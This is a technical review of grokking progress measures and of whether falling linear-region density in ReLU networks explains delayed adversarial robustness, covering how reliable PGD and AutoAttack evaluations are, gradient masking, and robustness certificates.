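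Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, on composing permutations of four objects, and on five-digit XOR, which compares binary numbers digit by digit. After training accuracy reached 100%, the linear mapping number fell steadily until test accuracy also reached 100%. In modular addition, this decline lasted from about step 200 to about step 7,600. Over this period, the linear mapping number had a roughly linear relationship with the test loss, while the weight norm's relationship with the test loss was more complicated.

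This looks like a useful progress measure, but the choice of layer matters. The fall appeared when linearity was measured from the first hidden layer to the output. In modular addition, the curves starting from the embeddings or the second hidden layer levelled off soon after memorization. Someone monitoring a new architecture wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

The measure can also rise after generalization. In the XOR task it moved between about 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues relate this to two ways a network can handle each of the five digits. It can treat the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) as one case, which gives three cases per digit and 15 in total, or keep them separate, which gives four per digit and 20 in total. The researchers leave a closer check of this explanation for later work. All three networks generalized, so the experiments can't show whether the measure would also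 fall in a network that keeps memorizing.

### Compression

A network that has learned a simple rule should be easier to compress than one that has memorized a table. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) test this in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* by measuring how far they can compress a network while changing its training loss by less than a limit ε. They replace its weight matrices with lower-rank approximations where this saves space, round the parameters to a coarse grid and compress the result with bzip2. They search over the rank and grid settings for the smallest file that stays within the loss limit.

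The experiments used transformers trained on addition, multiplication, subtraction and division modulo 113, with six random seeds per task. With regularization, the file size rose while the network memorized and fell as it generalized. Without regularization, the networks never generalized and the file size usually stayed high. Unlike the experiments with the linear mapping number, these include failed runs, which makes the evidence stronger.

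However, regularization might explain both results, because weight decay and the added penalty on rank make a network easier to compress and also help it generalize. The failed runs had neither, so they don't show how large the file would be for a regularized network that failed to generalize. Training the regularized networks on random labels would test this.

The measure also depends on good compression. Applying bzip2 directly to the weights gave an almost flat curve, because random detail left over from initialization and training takes up most of the file. Rounding alone did not show the rise and fall in the networks trained on addition and subtraction with weight decay.

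DeMoss and colleagues also allow quite a large change in loss. They mostly use ε = 1, which would let the typical probability of a correct answer fall from nearly 1 to about 0.37, but the rise and fall also appeared at other values of ε.

DeMoss and colleagues argue that the weight norm can't replace file size as a measure of how much information a network stores. In a simple model, a positive parameter with maximum size $\lambda$ and precision $\delta$ can store $\log_2(\lambda/\delta)$ bits. Halving $\lambda$ removes one bit, and so does doubling $\delta$, which stores the parameter half as precisely. Weight decay limits only the size, so a network with small weights can still store a lot of information if their values are precise enough.

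*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also reports that geometric and algorithmic measures of complexity drop together when networks grok modular arithmetic. It offers its explanation of the drop only as a hypothesis about how transformers train. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), however, found that the compressibility of networks trained on modular addition had a linear relationship with training loss in one regime, but no relationship with test loss in any regime. Compressibility can therefore track the progress of a single run without showing which of several trained networks generalizes best.

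### Energy efficiency

Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency*, summarize the work on region density and the linear mapping number but measure neither. They instead track efficiency, which they define as the average of training and test accuracy divided by the total energy used so far. They report that it declines smoothly through grokking, with no appreciable local increase.

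That can hardly be true in relative terms. In one set of runs, grokking occurred on average at epoch 12,329, only 42 epochs after the intervention that triggered it. At constant power, those epochs add about 0.3% to the energy used. If test accuracy rose from 30% to 90% in that time while training accuracy stayed at 100%, the average of the two would rise from 65% to 95%, and efficiency would increase by almost half. That increase would be too small to see on a curve that starts at epoch 1, where efficiency is thousands of times higher.

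### Runs that never generalize

An indicator that appears before grokking is useful only if it is absent, or at least weaker, when grokking doesn't follow. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple way to test this. Its low-loss regions are sets of network parameters with loss below a threshold, so they are unrelated to linear regions in the input space.

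A two-layer transformer trained on a random half of the 9,409 sums modulo 97 groks. In a second experiment, the split always kept each sum and its mirror image, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, on the same side. The network, the optimizer and the number of training examples stayed the same, but accuracy on the held-out sums remained low for all 150,000 epochs across ten random seeds.

They used these runs to check three proposed indicators:

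- **Slingshots.** These are sudden spikes in the training loss, which earlier work had linked to grokking. They still occurred.
- **Fourier components.** In a network that has grokked modular addition, a few frequencies dominate the output weights. Some frequencies also stood out in the failed runs, but much less strongly.
- **Training-set size.** Earlier work had proposed a minimum size for grokking. The size was the same as in the runs that grokked.

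The Fourier components do at least differ in strength between the two cases, so a threshold might separate them. Slingshots alone do not.

The idea of a minimum training-set size survives in a modified form. A network that has seen 3 + 8 gains little from 8 + 3, so Tian and colleagues count how many unordered pairs appear in the training set at least once. A random half covers about 3,550 of the 4,753 pairs, because either version is enough. The symmetric split covers only about half of them. They then varied both the size of the random training set and the share of mirror images that they kept together:

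| Share of sums in the training set | Mirror images kept together | Unordered pairs covered | Clear grokking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About half, by chance | 74.7% | Yes |
| 45% | About half, by chance | 69.5% | Yes |
| 40% | About half, by chance | 63.7% | No |
| 50% | 60% | 68.0% | Yes |
| 50% | 70% | 64.8% | No |
| 50% | All | 50.0% | No |

In both series, grokking appears somewhere between about 64% and 70% coverage. The failed runs therefore look like ordinary cases of too little data, even though the number of examples is the same.

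Tian and colleagues didn't test region density, and they cite Humayun and colleagues only as an example of grokking on images. Their two splits would make a good test because neither run uses weight decay and the fully connected layers contain ReLU neurons, so a sign change marks an actual bend in those layers. If the boundary-crossing count fell equally in both runs, it would reflect how well the network fits its training data. If it fell only with the random split, and before held-out accuracy began to rise, that would be the first strong evidence that density predicts generalization in this task.

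## Region density and adversarial robustness

Delayed robustness is a surprising finding, because Tsipras and co-workers, whom Humayun and colleagues cite, had described a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

### The evidence for delayed robustness

After each training step, Humayun and colleagues used the network's current weights to generate new adversarial examples from the test images, and measured the network's accuracy on them. A fixed set would have lost its effect as the weights changed and could have made the network look more robust than it was.

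The experiments used PGD with six limits ε on the change to any one input value: 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.20. In each step, the attack moved every value by 0.0156 in the direction that raised the classifier's error. It took 100 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets.

In the most striking run, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and almost equalled accuracy on unaltered test images after 200,000. Humayun and colleagues tried batch sizes of 64 to 512 for this architecture, so 200,000 steps correspond to between 256 and 2,048 epochs.

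Humayun and colleagues also saw delayed robustness in their other four main runs. In the MNIST run, it began at about step 10,000, at the same time as the late fall in density. They write on their project page that robustness started as soon as the partition changed, so the change gave little advance warning.

Robustness does not always increase steadily. In the MNIST network with enlarged initial weights, it rose and fell periodically, and at each peak the neuron boundaries were more concentrated around the decision boundary. An experimenter who saved only a few checkpoints could therefore badly misjudge the trend.

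Two other groups have reproduced the finding that adversarial accuracy rises as density falls late in training. Patel and Montúfar found this in MNIST networks at all three scales of initial weights, and Fahradyan and colleagues report it for the networks in which they replicated the late fall in density.

This is good evidence that the two changes often occur together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other, because much else changes over a long training run. In at least one exception, the CIFAR-10 network with batch normalization, the count eventually fell without a gain in robustness.

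### How large the perturbations were

Humayun and colleagues do not state the scale of the inputs, which is needed to interpret the perturbation size. Their step size of 0.0156 is 4/256, which suggests pixel values between 0 and 1. On that scale, ε = 0.03 allows a change of about eight grey levels out of 255.

However, many training programs standardize the pixels by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If the attack changed these standardized values, ε = 0.03 would be only about two grey levels, and ε = 0.20 would be about 13 instead of 51.

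This difference affects how surprising the ResNet18 result is. The usual benchmark attack on CIFAR-10 has a size of 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary training normally leaves a classifier with almost no accuracy against a strong attack of this size, so a network that nearly matched its clean accuracy without training on adversarial examples would be a remarkable exception. Humayun and colleagues don't say which of the six attack sizes gave the near match, so it is hard to compare with benchmark results.

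The larger attacks on CIFAR-10 were also weaker than their sizes suggest. Ten steps of 0.0156 can move a pixel by at most 0.156. If PGD starts from the original image, it can't reach a limit of 0.16 or 0.20, so the attacks with these two limits are identical. A random starting point lets some pixels move further, but ten steps are still too few to cross the permitted range. The MNIST attack avoids this problem because its 100 steps can cover a distance of 1.56.

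Fahradyan and colleagues mostly used much smaller perturbations:

| Network | Data | ε |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with shortcut connections | MNIST | 0.03 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 |
| ViT Tiny | CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 |
| ViT Small | Imagenette | 0.0025 |
| GPT | Shakespeare's text | 0.01, in embedding space |
| Pythia 160M | The Pile | 0.001, in embedding space |

The Pile is the text dataset used to train the Pythia models. The MNIST experiment is the closest replication because it uses the smallest perturbation size from the original work. It is still an easy test, since MNIST benchmarks commonly use a larger perturbation, ε = 0.3.

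For the ResNet18, the perturbation is a twelfth of the smallest original size. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it is less than one grey level, so an ordinary 8-bit image file could not store the change. The experiment shows that the network became less sensitive to tiny changes, but it doesn't confirm that a ResNet18 can resist a perturbation of 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

Even the small attacks extend far beyond the neighbourhoods in which the boundary-crossing count measures density. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.03 moves the image a Euclidean distance of $0.03\times\sqrt{784} = 0.84$. The count generally uses a radius of 0.005, about 170 times smaller. For the ResNet18 of Fahradyan and colleagues, the attack can move an image by about 0.14, while the count uses a radius of 0.001. The regions right next to an image could therefore grow without any change in the part of the input space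 where the attack finds adversarial examples.

### Attacks on token embeddings

Text is discrete and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so for language models Humayun and colleagues perturbed the token embeddings. They trained a GPT to predict the next character of Shakespeare's text. Late in training, the number of linear regions around the data kept falling while the model became more robust to perturbations of size 0.03.

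The altered vectors generally don't correspond to any character, so no user could type the adversarial input. A model that is robust to such changes may not be robust to misspellings, reworded sentences or prompts designed to mislead it.

Another difficulty is that an attack's effect depends on the scale of the embeddings. The GPT that Fahradyan and colleagues trained normalizes the representation at the start of each block and before the final output. Doubling all of its embeddings, along with everything each block adds to the representation, would not change the characters it predicts, because normalization cancels the factor of two. But a perturbation of size 0.01 would be half as large relative to the embeddings, so the attack would have less effect.

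The same change would lower the boundary-crossing count, because the radius used for counting is also fixed. If embeddings grow during training, the count could therefore fall and robustness could rise even if the model's predictions stayed the same for every text. Dividing ε and the radius by the typical size of an embedding at each checkpoint would show how much of the trend remains.

### When a failed attack is misleading

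PGD can show that a network is vulnerable but cannot prove that it is robust. If it finds no adversarial example, there may be none, or the attack may have missed one. This matters particularly for region migration, because a gradient-based attack has little gradient to follow when the network is flat around its data.

Consider two classifiers with a single input $x$ and data points at 0 and 1, one from each class. The first has the score $1-2x$. The second has a score of 1 up to $x = 0.45$, falls steeply to −1 at $x = 0.55$ and stays there. Both change their prediction at $x = 0.5$, so an attacker who can move the data point at 0 by 0.6 can fool either one. PGD succeeds against the first classifier but never leaves the data point on the second, because the gradient there is zero.

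The second classifier's function is flat around the data and steep near the decision boundary, which is the shape that region migration is supposed to produce. The classifier appears more robust under PGD, although its decision boundary is no further from the data. Small gradients do make it harder for PGD to find adversarial examples, as Patel and Montúfar argue, but this doesn't establish that fewer exist.

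Real networks are rarely exactly flat, but very confident predictions can have the same effect. With two classes, let $p$ again be the predicted probability of the correct class and $u$ the difference between the raw outputs. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to the input is

$$-(1-p)\,\nabla u .$$

At $u = 3$, the factor $1-p$ is about 0.05, and at $u = 10$ it is about 0.00005. PGD in this form uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so a small factor alone does not change its steps. But in 32-bit floating point, $p$ rounds to exactly 1 once $u$ exceeds about 17. If the program then computes $1-p$, the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. Some implementations keep a usable gradient at larger $u$, so the problem depends on the code as well as the network.

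This could make a network appear more robust just as region density falls. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, it can still reduce its cross-entropy loss by making $u$ larger, and most of the runs had no weight decay to limit this growth. Multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by ten changes neither the decision boundary nor the boundary-crossing count, but it raises $u$ from 3 to 30 and can stop PGD from working.

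The MNIST networks are less prone to this problem because their squared-error loss penalizes outputs that grow beyond their fixed targets.

AutoAttack reduces the risk of mistaking a failed search for robustness by combining four attacks:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and tries to increase the cross-entropy loss.
- **APGD-DLR** replaces that loss with the difference between the correct output and the largest wrong one, divided by the difference between the largest and third-largest outputs. Multiplying all outputs by ten leaves this ratio unchanged.
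- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that takes the input across the decision boundary.
- **Square** changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that help. It needs no gradients.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image passes only if it withstands all of them. Humayun and colleagues report that robustness to AutoAttack also increased late in training, and they take this as a sign that delayed robustness is universal. The experiment's caption omits the network and the perturbation size, so the result adds some support but can't establish how strong the effect was.

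Fahradyan and colleagues used AutoAttack throughout and concluded that gradient masking, where misleading gradients make attacks fail, doesn't explain the gains. They gave the three gradient-based attacks ten steps and five restarts, and allowed Square 2,000 queries per image. Standard AutoAttack uses 100 steps and 5,000 queries, so their test was weaker than the standard one.

For the image networks, their conclusion is reasonable within the range of perturbations they tested. APGD-DLR handles large outputs, and Square does not use gradients. The evidence for GPT and Pythia is weaker because all the attacks on these language models relied on gradients.

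Robustness can also improve while remaining poor. In the suppression experiment described earlier, the intact Pythia 160M kept only about 7% of its predictions under attack.

### Density, slope and margin

Even if the attacks are reliable and the network has become more robust, low region density isn't necessarily the cause. A linear classifier has no neuron boundaries, so its region density is zero everywhere, yet it can be very easy to attack.

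Take a linear classifier for MNIST images with 784 weights, each either 1 or −1. Suppose it gives an image a score of 10, and that a negative score means the other class. An attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by δ and raises every pixel with a negative weight by δ. The score falls by 784δ, so the prediction changes once δ exceeds

$$\frac{10}{784} \approx 0.013,$$

or about three grey levels. This ignores the limits on pixel values, which would stop the attacker from lowering a pixel that is already black.

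For any linear score, the smallest change per pixel that reaches the decision boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The numerator is the margin and the denominator measures the slope. Multiplying all the weights and the bias by ten also multiplies both of these by ten, so the classifier's robustness doesn't change.

Region density can also be very high around an image that is far from the decision boundary. Suppose a network gives an image a score of 10 and has 1,000 first-layer neurons whose boundaries all pass within 0.001 of it. Each neuron has a weight vector of length 1 and adds its output to the score with a weight of 0.001. Moving the image by a distance of 1 then changes the score by at most 1, so no change shorter than 10 can alter the prediction.

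Low density makes the slope and margin at an image more informative. In a large linear region, the slope stays the same for some distance, so one can work out from a single gradient where the score would reach zero. In a small region, the slope may change before the input reaches that point.

### Certificates from region size

This reasoning leads to a certificate, a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance of an input. Let $d_R$ be the distance from the input to the nearest neuron boundary, as computed earlier from the network's pre-activations and their gradients. Let $d_D$ be the distance to the decision boundary that the network would have if the affine function of the current region held everywhere. For a two-class score $s$, that distance is

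$$d_D = \frac{|s(\mathbf{x})|}{\lVert\nabla s(\mathbf{x})\rVert}.$$

With more classes, one calculates this distance for the difference between the predicted class and each of the others, and takes the smallest.

No change to the input shorter than both $d_R$ and $d_D$ can alter the prediction. If $d_D$ is smaller, the nearest point on the decision boundary lies inside the region, so $d_D$ is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. If $d_R$ is smaller, the prediction is guaranteed only up to $d_R$, because the slope may change beyond the edge of the region. For an attack that limits the change per pixel, one replaces the length of each gradient with the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

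The small network from the first section shows both cases, with the sign of $s$ deciding the class:

| Input | $d_R$ | $d_D$ | Guaranteed distance | True distance to the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.05 | 0.141 | 0.05 | 0.158 |

At the second input, the guarantee covers less than a third of the true distance. The input lies in the small triangle, and the third neuron's boundary is only 0.05 away.

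For ordinary networks on images, the guarantee is far too small to be useful. Based on Hanin and Rolnick's measurements on MNIST, the nearest neuron boundary in an MLP with four layers of width 200 is on average about 0.0005 to 0.002 away. An attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.03 can move an MNIST image a Euclidean distance of 0.84. Even if region migration made the regions a hundred times wider, the guarantee would still leave most of that distance uncovered.

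Checking several regions can extend the certificate. At (0.7, 0.4), only the second and third neurons can change sign within a distance of 0.1, so the disc contains at most four activation patterns. The second neuron's pre-activation is at most 0.241 there. Since $s = 0.3 - \max(0, z_2) + \max(0, z_3)$ as long as the first neuron is off, $s$ is at least 0.059 throughout the disc. The prediction is therefore safe up to a distance of 0.1, twice what a single region guarantees.

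Each additional neuron that can change sign may double the number of patterns to check. Low region density therefore reduces the computation needed to prove that a network is robust, even when it doesn't make the network more robust.

In 2019, Croce and co-workers introduced a training method that adds a penalty to the loss when a training point is too close to the edge of its linear region or to the decision boundary. The penalty needs both parts because enlarging the regions alone could produce a fragile linear classifier, while moving only the decision boundary away from the points could leave the regions too small for a robustness certificate.

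This method deliberately enlarges the regions and aims to prove robustness, whereas delayed robustness arises in ordinary training. Patel and Montúfar also cite a 2023 algorithm by Humayun and co-workers that uses the structure of linear regions to improve robustness. Neither approach tests whether the growth of regions in ordinary training causes delayed robustness.

### From density to the average gradient

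Patel and Montúfar try to explain the link between density and robustness in two steps. They first show that low density near the data limits the network's average slope there. Then they show, for one-dimensional inputs, that a small enough average slope rules out adversarial examples.

The first step is their Theorem 7, which applies to networks with one output. Let $\bar g$ be the average length of the output's gradient over the data and the bias noise, a quantity they call total variation. Let $\bar f$ be the expected boundary density and $L$ the number of layers. For each layer, the rest of the network has some greatest possible slope with respect to that layer's output, and $C$ is the largest of these slopes. The theorem has the form

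$$\frac{L\,c_\eta}{C}\,\bar g - \text{corrections} \;\le\; \bar f, \qquad c_\eta = \frac{0.4}{\sigma}\,e^{-\eta^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and η is any positive number.

The proof uses the fact that a change in the input must pass through every layer to reach the output. The length of the output's gradient is therefore at most $C$ times the sum of the gradient lengths of the neurons in any one layer. Adding this inequality over all $L$ layers bounds $L\bar g$ by $C$ times the sum over all neurons. The expected boundary density is a weighted version of the same sum, with the largest weights on neurons whose pre-activations are near zero and a weight of at least $c_\eta$ on those within η of zero.

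The corrections account for neurons further from zero and for neurons with no active path to the output, though the latter hardly matter in wide networks. The correction for neurons further from zero can be important, because a neuron whose boundary is many σ from the data can be very steep and still add almost nothing to the density.

For example, one can build the linear classifier from ReLU neurons with positive biases large enough to keep them active for every valid image. The density near the data is then almost zero, however steep the network is. The theorem still holds, but only because the corrections are large enough to make the left side uninformative, so the theorem can't rule out a fragile network with low density.

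Changing η doesn't remove the problem, because a small η leaves more neurons in the corrections and a large one shrinks the constant $c_\eta$. Patel and Montúfar found that η = 1 made the bound tightest in their MNIST tests. At that η, the constant would be about 0.24 with σ = 1. With σ = 0.05, which they used for the network that reproduces the picture of a rabbit, it would be about $10^{-86}$, making the bound useless.

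### From the average gradient to adversarial examples

The second step, Proposition 6, applies to networks with a single input. Suppose the network gives a data point a score above γ, where a negative score means the other class, and the probability density of the data is at least $c$ everywhere within a distance ε of the point. If $\bar g \le c\gamma$, there is no adversarial example within that distance.

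To reach a negative score, the function would have to fall by more than γ somewhere between the data point and the adversarial example. The integral of its absolute slope over that stretch would then exceed γ. Since the data density is at least $c$ there, the average absolute slope would exceed $c\gamma$, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument works only in one dimension, where a narrow fall has to be steep and so raises the average slope as much as a wide one. In higher dimensions, a fall can also be narrow in the other directions, and then few data points lie where the function is steep.

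For example, let the data be uniform with density 1, and let the score be 1 everywhere except inside a small ball of radius ρ. From the edge of the ball to its centre, the score falls evenly from 1 to −1. The slope inside is $2/\rho$, and the contribution to the average gradient is this slope times the ball's volume. For ρ = 0.01, the contribution depends on the number of inputs as follows:

| Number of inputs | Volume of the ball | Contribution to the average gradient |
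|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2\rho$ | 4 |
| 2 | $\pi\rho^2$ | 0.063 |
| 3 | $\tfrac43\pi\rho^3$ | 0.00084 |

With 784 inputs, the contribution is far too small for any experiment to detect. But every data point within 0.01 of the centre has an adversarial example less than 0.01 away. So an average over the data cannot rule out adversarial examples in image space, no matter how small the average is. The expected boundary density is also an average over the data, so it can miss such a spike if the neuron boundaries that form the spike stay close to the ball.

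Proposition 6 also assumes that there is data throughout the neighbourhood, but most small random changes to a photograph produce noise patterns that real photographs don't contain. An attacker can use these altered photographs even though they hardly affect any average over real images.

### Runs in which density and gradient diverge

In the MNIST network with initial weights at twice the standard scale, density and the average gradient fell late in training, and adversarial accuracy rose. This fits Patel and Montúfar's explanation. With initial weights at the standard scale, density also fell and adversarial accuracy also rose, but the average gradient increased sharply late in training. A smaller average gradient therefore can't be the general reason for the gain in robustness.

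Theorem 7 allows the density to fall while the gradient rises if $C$, the greatest slope of the later layers, also increases. Patel and Montúfar estimated $C$ by multiplying the weight matrices of the later layers and taking the largest singular value of the product. With this estimate, their lower bound on the density fell along with the density. They repeated the experiment eight times to check that the bound behaved consistently. They conclude that larger values of $C$, and not a loose bound, can explain the rising gradient.

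Their estimate can be too low, however, because it treats every neuron as active. The function $\max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1)$ has a slope of 1 between 0 and 1, where only the first neuron is active. When both are active, their slopes cancel, so multiplying the weights gives an estimate of zero. A rising estimate therefore doesn't prove that the network's greatest slope rose, though the explanation is plausible.

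If the attacks in these runs were reliable, the margins probably grew faster than the gradients. One could test this by dividing each test image's margin by the sum of the absolute values of the entries in its gradient. This ratio gives the exact change per pixel needed to reach the decision boundary for the linear classifier, and an estimate for a ReLU network that is reliable only within the image's linear region. A rise in the ratio at the standard weight scale would explain how the network became more robust while its gradients grew.
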